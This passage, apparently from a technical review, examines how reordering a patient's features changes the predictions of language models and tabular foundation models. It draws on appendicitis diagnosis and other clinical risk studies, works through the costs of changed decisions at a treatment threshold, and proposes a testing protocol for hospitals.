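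Processing the options without the question reduced accuracy much more than separating them from one another. Accuracy on questions with a negation, such as "which of these is not a metal", was 44.4 per cent, compared with 68.0 per cent for the ordinary model. Without the question, the model has no information about which details of an option will matter.

In the invented patient's prompt, the question comes after the features, so under tree attention no feature could attend to it. Putting the question first would fix this.

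An order-invariant model can be less accurate than an order-sensitive one. The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter version, which scored 74.3 per cent in any order. A slightly larger released model, d3-mini, averaged 78.9 per cent and still answered 72.7 per cent of questions correctly in every order tested. The two models had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tree attention, but someone choosing between finished models may have to weigh accuracy against stability.

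None of these experiments treated the features of a record as a set. Because options are alternatives, a model can judge most of them one by one. Features often have to be combined, as with age and creatinine, so separating them might hurt accuracy more than separating options does. But the final tokens can still attend to all features in every layer, and a record is short, which might limit the harm. The result would also resemble the invariant form from *Deep Sets*. A natural next experiment would be to fine-tune a model in this way on patient records.

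Users of closed commercial models can't change the attention mask. They can only sort the features or average predictions over several orders, unless the provider offers an invariant mode.

### How TabPFN reads a table

Tabular foundation models avoid much of the problem because they never turn the table into text. TabPFN receives the labelled records and the new record as one table and treats every cell as a token. Its two-way attention alternates between rows and columns. In the row step, each cell attends to the other cells in its row, which combines the features of one patient. In the column step, it attends to the cells in its column, which compares a patient's creatinine, for example, with that of other patients. The attention over features has no left-to-right mask.

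Liu and colleagues shuffled the features in their ten-feature task and measured the change in TabPFN's average error, over 100 generated datasets for each row of the table:

| Labelled records | Average error | Change after the shuffle | In absolute terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.050 | 2.83% | 0.030 |
| 20 | 0.704 | 3.04% | 0.021 |
| 500 | 0.104 | 1.34% | 0.0014 |
| 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.75% | 0.0007 |

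Repeated runs of TabPFN with the same feature order gave identical predictions, so the changes in its predictions come from the order. These changes became smaller with more data, but GPT-4o-mini's did not.

Biloš and colleagues traced the remaining sensitivity in version 2 of TabPFN to specific parts of the model. TabPFN groups features in pairs and, because it has no feature names to tell them apart, adds a vector to each pair that depends on the pair's position in the table. When the researchers set the weights that produce this vector to zero, accuracy on their 49 classification datasets did not change. The model also became exactly invariant to swapping the two features in a pair and to reordering the pairs.

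Moving a feature into a different pair can still change the prediction. Ten features can form 945 different sets of pairs, so the edit reduces the number of possible predictions for one patient from 3.6 million to at most 945. A similar edit to another model, TabICLv2, removes its rotary position encoding with almost no loss of accuracy, but it guarantees invariance only to rotations.

### Why tabular models encode position

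Position encodings help a model match each value to its feature. Suppose a table has three yes-or-no features, all eight combinations of values are equally common, and the outcome always equals the first feature. A model that reduces each row to an unordered collection of values can use only the number of times "yes" occurs. If that number is zero or three, it determines the outcome. If it is one, the first feature is "no" in two of the three possible rows, so the best prediction is right two thirds of the time. The best accuracy is the same if the number is two. The model can therefore get at most six of the eight rows right, or 75 per cent. Biloš and colleagues prove a general version of this limit.

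The first version of TabICL shows how much a trained model can depend on its position encoding. Removing the encoding from the finished model lowered accuracy by about 15 points, but training the model from scratch without it lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, from 82.9 to 82.1 per cent.

Mitra has no position encoding, yet its accuracy is 86.0 per cent, between TabPFNv2 (85.4) and TabICLv2 (86.4). The researchers think it can do without one because it includes the outcomes from the first layer onward and never compresses a row into a single vector. The model can therefore identify a feature by how its values relate to the outcome across records, instead of by its place in the table.

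In a serialized record, each value appears next to its feature's name, so a language model could ignore the order of the features without confusing one with another.

### Whether a small residue matters

Liu and colleagues argue that TabPFN's remaining sensitivity is a concern even if it is small. They think a competent tool for fitting data should not respond to order beyond what the randomness of its own training explains. Few people, they argue, would trust a calculator whose sums depended on the order of the numbers, even if the differences were small. They also point out that TabPFN is explicitly designed to be invariant to order and still does not fully achieve this.

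The opposing argument is that a user who rejected TabPFN because of its sensitivity to order and switched to a random forest would get steadier but much worse predictions. With 4,000 training records, a shuffle barely affected the forest, but its average error was 0.485, more than five times that of TabPFN. The calculator comparison also leaves out the error that predictions, unlike sums, have regardless of order. Noise in the data alone produces an average error of 0.08 in this task, so a change of 0.0007 is negligible by comparison.

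The second argument seems stronger on this artificial task, with plenty of data, but it does not hold for every table. In tests by Biloš and colleagues, reordering the features of a real dataset changed accuracy by up to 8 points in models without the edits, which is more than the difference between many competing methods. Whether the remaining order sensitivity is harmless therefore has to be measured on the dataset in question.

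The disagreement may no longer matter for tables, because models can now be exactly invariant to feature order without losing accuracy. Biloš and colleagues recommend building this invariance into new models from the start, as in Mitra. Developers could then average predictions over different versions of a model instead of different feature orders.

### Adding a language model to a tabular one

Language models are attractive mainly because they can use what the features mean, while TabPFN and similar models do not use this information. Some systems combine both kinds of model. The language model may only extract facts from text for a conventional model, or it may contribute its own summary of each record.

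*Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (Schindler, Schambach and Höhne, 2026) describes CASE, a method developed at the software company SAP that works in the second way. CASE gives a language model a sample of labelled rows, followed by the row itself as text. The model is a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 that was trained further on tables. CASE then compresses the model's internal representation of the row to 32 numbers and adds these to the original features. TabICLv2 or another tabular model makes the prediction.

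The language model reads the features from left to right, so CASE isn't guaranteed to make the same predictions when their order changes. The team tested it with the columns in five random orders on two collections of datasets with many text entries. Average accuracy ranged from 80.7 to 81.3 per cent on the first collection and from 85.8 to 86.2 per cent on the second. For tasks with a numerical target, the share of variation that the predictions explained stayed within 0.2 points on the first collection and ranged from 66.6 to 68.9 per cent on the second.

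A statistical test showed no significant difference between the five orders, but it was very unlikely to detect one. The test ranked the orders within each dataset and checked whether any ranked higher across datasets. Each table was shuffled at random, so the "third order" of one table has nothing in common with the third order of another. Even if order had a large effect within every table, none of the five would rank consistently higher.

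The narrow ranges are more informative, although averages over many datasets can hide larger changes in individual datasets. CASE is probably fairly stable because the tabular model still receives the original features directly, so a change in the language model's summary affects only part of its input. The language model was also trained on the same varied collection of tables as TabuLa-8B, which lost little accuracy when Gardner and colleagues shuffled its features.

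## Clinical risk assessment and other decisions about one person

Doctors who see a child with abdominal pain must decide, often within hours, whether the cause is appendicitis. Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, tested whether language models make the same diagnosis in these cases when the same facts are reordered. They also built a system in which a language model only extracts the facts and a conventional method makes the prediction.

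### Appendicitis notes in two orders

The data came from 202 children in Regensburg and 301 in Düsseldorf. Both hospitals' records were tables, so the researchers inserted each child's values into a fixed template, and Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the result as a natural-sounding note. For the second version, they swapped the two halves of the filled-in template before Llama rewrote it. Six language models then answered "appendicitis" or "no appendicitis" for each note. The table shows their accuracy:

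| Model | Regensburg, original | Regensburg, swapped | Düsseldorf, original | Düsseldorf, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75.2% | 51.5% | 72.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 62.4% | 70.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3% | 58.4% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 73.8% | 51.5% | 64.8% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 47.5% | 70.8% | 72.1% |
| OASST-Pythia-12B | 43.6% | 44.6% | 73.1% | 74.1% |

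After the swap, accuracy fell for five of the six models in Regensburg but rose for all six in Düsseldorf. The "marked degradation" reported in the study's abstract describes only the Regensburg results.

This is partly because the three commercial models diagnosed appendicitis more often after the swap. In Regensburg, GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 103 children from the original notes and 124 from the swapped ones. In Düsseldorf, the number rose from 162 to 209. Since 76 per cent of the Düsseldorf children had appendicitis, compared with 43 per cent in Regensburg, an extra positive diagnosis was much more likely to be right in Düsseldorf.

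That can't be the whole explanation, because the two hospitals also differ on the Youden index, which is less affected by how common the disease is. The index adds the share of sick children a model detects to the share of healthy children it clears, then subtracts one, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. After the swap, o3-pro diagnosed appendicitis more readily in Düsseldorf, but its index stayed at 0.48. In Regensburg its index fell from 0.55 to 0.10, so it lost most of its ability to tell sick children from healthy ones. The study does not explain the difference.

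Bateni and Abdolali do not report a flip rate, but their counts give a lower limit. In Düsseldorf, GPT-5.5 correctly diagnosed 152 sick children before the swap and 189 after it, so at least 37 diagnoses changed. It correctly identified 61 healthy children before the swap and 51 after it, so at least 10 more changed. That makes at least 47 of 301 diagnoses, or 16 per cent. Across the three commercial models and two hospitals, the lower limit ranges from 12 to 24 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because opposite changes cancel out in these counts.

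Order may not account for all of this. Llama rewrote the two versions separately, so their wording also differed, and the rewriting introduced errors. When the researchers checked 31 of the Regensburg notes against the tables, they found 21 mistakes among about 620 facts. The study reports no same-order control, in which Llama would rewrite the original template a second time and the researchers would compare the diagnoses from the two rewrites. Mistakes in 3 per cent of the facts could hardly explain o3-pro's fall in accuracy from 75 to 52 per cent, but they could explain some of the smaller changes.

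### Extracting the facts and predicting separately

The alternative system, ClaMPAPP, uses the language model only to read the note. Llama-3.1-8B fills in a fixed list of features, such as temperature, white blood cell count and the diameter of the appendix. A simple program then deletes any values outside plausible limits, such as a temperature above 42 °C. Finally, an XGBoost model trained on data from 580 other children from Regensburg predicts the risk of appendicitis.

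XGBoost receives each value in its own field, so the order of the note can affect the prediction only by changing what Llama extracts. Extraction should be more stable than diagnosis because each value is either in the text or not, and finding it requires no weighing of one fact against another. These were the results:

| | Regensburg, original | Regensburg, swapped | Düsseldorf, original | Düsseldorf, swapped |
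|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.1% | 80.7% | 80.7% | 76.4% |
| Missed cases | 2 | 0 | 15 | 17 |
| False alarms | 28 | 39 | 43 | 54 |

In Regensburg, the same Llama model lost 19 points of accuracy when it made the diagnosis itself and 4 points when it only extracted facts. At least 13 diagnoses changed in each hospital, or 6 and 4 per cent, well below the lower limits for the commercial models. The hybrid found every case of appendicitis in the swapped Regensburg notes, so the notes must still have contained the important facts, and the language models failed to use them.

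After the swap in Düsseldorf, the hybrid missed 17 cases, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 36 for o3-pro, but it was about 3 points less accurate than either. It raised a false alarm for 54 of the 71 healthy children. Its results for the original Düsseldorf notes are uncertain because all four counts match those the study reports for LightGBM, another method, applied directly to the tables. One of the two sets may be a copying error.

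The accuracy comparison also favours the hybrid for reasons unrelated to order. XGBoost learned from hundreds of local patients, and the extracted features include the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives. The check for plausible values can't catch a temperature that is wrong but plausible, such as 38 °C.

A hospital that already stores its features in a table can give them to XGBoost without a language model, so field order is no longer a concern. In Regensburg, XGBoost alone was more accurate than the hybrid, at 89.5 per cent. Conventional methods often predict better than language models. Wang, You and colleagues (2025) compared 15 language models with six conventional ones on intensive care records in *REACT-LLM*. For deaths in hospital, XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.909 and the best language model reached 0.870. For readmission within 30 days, logistic regression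 reached 0.733, while most of the language models scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

The case for a language model is stronger when there are few past patients to learn from. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) predicted sepsis deaths, gastric cancer spread and leukaemia type. When given ten labelled patients, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B ranked new patients better than every conventional method they tried, including TabPFN. Feature order therefore matters most for rare diseases and small hospitals, because developers there have the most reason to use a language model and the least data to check it.

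### An earlier test on hospital cases

Older models already showed order effects in clinical cases. In 2024, researchers tested three 70-billion-parameter models based on Llama 2, using the records of 2,400 patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis or one of two other abdominal conditions. Each prompt began with the history of the illness, followed by the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. The researchers tried all six orders of these last three parts.

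Llama 2 Chat's accuracy for pancreatitis varied by 18 percentage points between orders. The largest differences for the other two models were 7.9 and 5.4 points, both for inflammation of the gallbladder. No order was best for every disease, so a doctor would have needed to know the patient's disease already to choose the most accurate order.

These models are far weaker than current ones, and the test moved whole sections of a record rather than single features. The appendicitis results show that the problem still affected GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but it is hard to say how much without a control.

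### A stable ranking of unstable scores

The results look more reassuring in a study that compared patients in pairs. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis*, fine-tuned two small open models to predict which of two patients would die or break a bone first. Their system, LLMSurvival, scores a new patient by comparing them with 50 earlier patients. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model predicts that the new patient will have the event first.

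The main measure is the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the scores rank correctly. For deaths in intensive care, the Llama version reached 0.776, compared with 0.753 for Cox regression, the standard statistical method. The team randomised the order of the two patients during training and testing. Always putting the earlier patient first changed the C-index by less than 0.004 on average in all four combinations of model and task.

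The team had set 0.01 as the largest difference they would consider unimportant. Only one of the four confidence intervals, the one for deaths predicted with Llama, lies entirely within that bound. The other three do not rule out a larger effect. The comparison was also mild, because a random order puts the earlier patient first about half the time, so about half of the prompts did not change.

Like the AUC, the C-index can stay the same while individual decisions change. If the model slightly favours whichever patient comes second in a comparison, always putting the new patient after the earlier one raises every new patient's score. Three new patients with scores of 0.15, 0.18 and 0.40 might move to 0.19, 0.23 and 0.46. Their ranking and the C-index stay the same, but the patient who scored 0.18 is now above a threshold of 0.20.

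Another of the team's tests shows how much patients' scores can vary while their ranking stays stable. Wei and colleagues drew 100 different sets of 50 comparison patients and scored everyone with each set. The standard deviation of a patient's score was on average 14 per cent of its mean, which they call relatively low. For a patient with a mean score of 0.50, that is a standard deviation of 0.07, the same as chance alone would produce with 50 comparisons (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.07). If the hospital acts at 0.55, such a patient has about a one in four chance of reaching the threshold with a random set. Yet changing how they chose the comparison patients altered the C-index, which measures how well the scores rank patients, by less than 0.005 on average.

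This variation comes from the choice of comparison patients, not their order, and more comparisons would reduce it. LLMSurvival writes each patient's features in a fixed order, and the team did not test other orders.

### Other changes to a clinical prompt

Two further studies did not test feature order, but they found that a model's risk estimates for the same patient can change with details of the prompt.

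Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to estimate the risk of death for 435 patients with a brain haemorrhage, using the same 18 features in four different prompts. Some prompts included examples, and some asked for step-by-step reasoning. The AUC stayed between 0.861 and 0.874, but at a threshold of 0.5, the share of survivors whom the model correctly placed below it ranged from 38 to 67 per cent.

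Those two extremes came from the prompts with examples, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Their AUCs were almost the same, at 0.864 and 0.861, but the published rates imply that the two prompts put at least 109 of the 435 patients, a quarter, on different sides of the threshold. When Kuo and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each prompt, accuracy was between 75 and 76 per cent for all four, which suggests that the prompts had mainly raised or lowered the predicted risks overall.

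The examples were all patients who had died, which may have raised the predicted risks. The team also ran each prompt only once, so the differences include some run-to-run variation. Still, the appendicitis results from Düsseldorf suggest that order can also shift the overall level of predicted risk, which the AUC does not measure.

In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) added irrelevant features, such as whether the person likes chocolate or picks up litter, to 50 invented patient profiles. Four models estimated the risk of a hospital stay five times for each version of a profile. In most combinations of model and prompt, the estimates moved further from those for the original profiles as the number of irrelevant features grew.

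The largest change came with the first five additions. Panda and colleagues conclude that a little irrelevant information is enough to disturb the models, but run-to-run variation accounts for part of that change. They measured the absolute difference from the original estimate, which would be above zero even if the additions had no effect. The later increases are better evidence that irrelevant information affects the models, and they matter because real records contain many irrelevant entries.

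### Which patients are affected

Suppose that a patient's predicted risk has a mean of m and a standard deviation of s across orderings, and that the hospital acts at a threshold of t. If the risks follow a normal distribution, the chance that a random ordering puts the patient on the other side of the threshold from m is

Φ(−|m − t| / s),

where Φ (capital phi) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. With t = 0.20, s = 0.03 and m = 0.18, the mean is two thirds of a standard deviation from the threshold, and the chance is about 25 per cent. With m = 0.10, it is under 0.1 per cent.

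The table gives the chance for other values, again with a threshold of 0.20:

| Mean risk | s = 0.01 | s = 0.03 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | under 0.01% | 0.04% | 2.3% |
| 0.14 | under 0.01% | 2.3% | 12% |
| 0.18 | 2.3% | 25% | 34% |
| 0.19 | 16% | 37% | 42% |

We can add up these chances to estimate how many patients across a hospital would fall on the other side of the threshold. If s is in percentage points and about d patients fall within each percentage point of risk around the threshold, the expected number is roughly 0.8 × s × d. With s = 3 and ten patients per percentage point, that is 24 patients. The number is higher if the hospital sets its threshold at a risk level that many patients are close to.

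The formula fails when predicted risks jump between extremes. Bigan and Dufour found that their models' raw probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1. If a patient's risk is 0.95 in one ordering out of ten and 0.01 in the other nine, the mean is 0.104 and the standard deviation is 0.28. The formula then gives a 37 per cent chance of crossing a threshold of 0.20, but the true chance is 10 per cent. For such a model, it is better to count how many orderings cross the threshold.

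Calibration converts a model's raw probabilities into ones that match how often the outcome occurs, and Bigan and Dufour found that their models needed it. It increases the differences between orderings if it stretches the range around the threshold, and reduces them if it compresses that range. The standard deviation therefore has to be calculated from the calibrated risks that the hospital will use.

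### What a changed decision costs

It might seem that flips near the threshold hardly matter. A hospital that acts at a risk of 20 per cent implicitly considers the harm of an unnecessary intervention to be a quarter of the benefit of a needed one, because at that risk the two balance:

0.20 × benefit = 0.80 × harm.

Measured against the benefit of treating someone who needs it, treating a patient with a true risk of 18 per cent has an expected benefit of 18 per cent and an expected harm of 0.82 × 25 = 20.5 per cent, a net loss of 2.5 per cent. For a patient with a true risk of 10 per cent, the net loss would be 12.5 per cent, but such a patient is rarely treated when s is small. On this view, order effects mostly change decisions in which the expected benefit and harm were nearly equal.

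The argument is a good reason not to treat every flip as a serious error, but it depends on a patient's mean predicted risk across orderings being close to the true risk, and on reordering changing the prediction only slightly. In the haemorrhage study, the general level of predicted risk differed so much between prompts that the mean over orderings for any single prompt could be far from the true risk. And if a model's predictions jump from near 0 to near 1, a flip can affect a patient who is far from the threshold, and the expected loss can be large.

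The calculation also leaves out how the loss is distributed among patients. An average loss of 2.5 per cent could come from a single patient, out of many, who did not get needed treatment because of the layout of a form.

### Two hospitals with different forms

Two patients with identical records could get different decisions at two hospitals that use the same model and threshold, because the hospitals' forms list the attributes in different orders. One form might begin with age and end with blood tests, while the other begins with blood tests. If the mean risk is 0.18, s is 0.03 and the two layouts act like independent random orderings, the chance that the hospitals decide differently is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 38 per cent.

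The patient who receives no treatment has a reasonable complaint. Hospitals often treat similar patients differently, but they can usually give a reason, such as a shortage of beds or a difference in medical opinion. Here the difference has no reason related to the patient's health. The patient is also unlikely to find out about it, because each hospital's own decisions look consistent.

The model's diagnoses could also differ systematically between the two layouts. In Düsseldorf, GPT-5.5 diagnosed appendicitis in 47 more children with the swapped notes than with the original ones. If the order caused that, a hospital that used the swapped order would investigate or operate on many more children. The formula for a single patient assumes that the order is chosen at random each time, but a hospital uses the same order for every patient.

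Requiring all hospitals to use one layout would prevent unequal treatment caused by differences in layout, but a poor layout would cause the same errors at every hospital. The same applies to lenders and employers. Two banks that use the same model could reach different decisions about one applicant because their forms list income and debts in different orders.

### Other arbitrary choices

Feature order is one of several arbitrary choices that can affect a prediction. In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned T0, the model used in *TabLLM*, 40 times on each of six public datasets. The versions differed only in their random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. They had similar accuracy but gave conflicting predictions for 6 to 29 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and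 the number of training examples.

These any-flip rates are the share of cases for which at least one of 40 models gave a different prediction. Two randomly chosen models disagreed on only 2 to 11 per cent of cases. On the German credit data, the models were right about 71 or 72 per cent of the time, and 17 to 23 per cent of applicants would have received a different prediction from at least one of them. More training examples did not reliably lower the any-flip rate. Going from 64 to 512 examples lowered it from 19 to 8 per cent on a dataset about cars but raised it from 6 to 18 per cent on one about heart disease.

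Conventional clinical models can also give the same patient different predictions, depending on which sample of data they were trained on. Statisticians test for this by drawing many new samples from the training data, refitting the model on each, and comparing the predictions for each patient. When the original dataset is small, the predictions can differ widely even if average performance hardly changes. Replacing a language model with XGBoost therefore removes the effect of feature order but not the effect of the training sample.

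Feature order deserves special attention even though some arbitrary choice, such as the training seed, will always influence a borderline case. Hospitals that use the same model share its seed, but their layouts can vary, so order can make their results differ for the same patient. Order is also much easier to investigate, because testing another order requires only another prompt, while testing another seed requires training another model.

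Hamman and colleagues looked for a way to identify unstable predictions without that training. Their measure makes small random changes to a record's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, and combines the resulting probabilities:

stability = average of f(xᵢ) − average of |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|.

Here f(x) is the model's probability for its predicted class, and f(xᵢ) is the probability after the i-th small change. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90. Over 30 small changes, the average probability is 0.80 and the average distance from 0.90 is 0.12. The stability is then 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

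With 128 training examples, this stability measure usually tracked disagreement between the 40 models better than the model's own confidence did. On a large dataset of hospital readmissions, 20 per cent of predictions were confident but had low stability, so a doctor relying on confidence alone would have had no warning about them. Developers could apply the same formula to reordered records instead of altered embeddings. This would give each patient a warning score for order effects, and it would work with any model that reports probabilities.

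### Doctors and the order of findings

Doctors are also sensitive to order. In experiments, doctors who received the same findings in a different order gave different estimates of how likely a diagnosis was. It would therefore be unfair to reject a language model for having the same weakness, and a model with a small order effect could still make a doctor's decisions more consistent.

Perfect invariance is too high a standard for deciding whether to use a model. The relevant comparison is between doctors' decisions with the model and their decisions without it. None of the studies here made this comparison for order effects, so we don't know whether a model's order effect tends to cancel a doctor's or add to it. If the doctor and the model both rely on the same form, their order effects could easily be in the same direction.

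A model's order effect is in some ways more worrying than a doctor's, because a model that hundreds of hospitals use with one layout would repeat the same distortion in every similar case. Doctors vary in how they read a record, and a doctor who is unsure can go back to an earlier result or examine the patient again. The effect is also easier to deal with in a model. A hospital can run one patient's record through the model in 20 orders overnight, whereas a doctor would remember the earlier readings. The hospital can then sort the features, average over orderings or choose another method.

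### A test before use

A hospital that plans to use a language model for risk assessment could test it as follows:

1. Take recent local patients, including unclear cases, and use the exact prompt, model version and threshold planned for real use.
2. Decide in advance how many extra changed decisions would be acceptable.
3. For each patient, run the usual prompt twice and a reordered prompt once, in mixed order on the same day. Draw a new random ordering for each patient, but keep dated events in sequence.
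4. Subtract the flip rate between the two identical prompts from the flip rate after reordering, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
5. Repeat the comparison with each layout that a participating hospital or records system really uses, and check whether the average risk rises or falls.

The random orderings in the third step show how sensitive the model is to feature order in general. They may hide a systematic shift because their effects partly cancel, but the real layouts in the fifth step can reveal it.

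The number of patients depends strongly on how much the model varies between identical runs. Suppose that the bound is one percentage point and that reordering adds half a point to the flip rate:

| Flips on rerun | Flips after reordering | Patients | 90% interval for the excess | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.5% | 1,000 | −0.6 to 1.6 points | not shown |
| 2.0% | 2.5% | 5,000 | 0.0 to 1.0 points | yes, barely |
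| 0% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 0.1 to 0.9 points | yes |

These intervals assume that the predictions that flip in the two comparisons are for different patients. If the same borderline patients' predictions flip in both, the intervals are narrower. Even then, the test can be much smaller if the model gives identical answers to identical prompts, which is a practical reason to run an open model with software that guarantees this.

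The hospital should also check which patients are affected. The flip rate could be low overall but high among older patients, for example, if more of them have risks near the threshold. In routine use, the hospital could run several orderings for patients near the threshold and refer the case to a doctor whenever the decisions differ. This limits the extra work to a small group of patients.

When a model passes a hospital's test, the result applies only to that model and the prompt used. Wang and colleagues found that the best format for patient data differed between types of model. JSON helped open models and narrative text helped small ones, so a developer who changes the model may also change the format. Services that update without notice are even harder to test. Kuo and colleagues used the ChatGPT website and could identify the model as GPT-5.3 Instant but not the exact version, so nobody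 can be certain of repeating their test on the same system.

### What the rules ask for

Current rules address robustness in general terms. In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. Bateni and Abdolali summarise these as covering data quality, transparency, validation and monitoring after deployment. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their use. Neither text specifies a test that reorders the features of a record.

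Kuo and colleagues found that no single reporting guideline fully covered their comparison of a language model with a conventional prediction model. At a minimum, a report on a clinical language model should give the full prompt with its feature order, the exact model version, the number of orderings and repeats, and the flip rate at the threshold doctors will use. Panda and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should treat the prompt as a controlled part of the method and test several models with several prompts.

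A supplier could validate a model on thousands of patients with the attributes in one order, report an excellent AUC, and meet a general validation requirement without testing any other order. A hospital that wants to know how the order of fields on its own forms affects predictions for its patients will have to ask the supplier for that test or run it itself.
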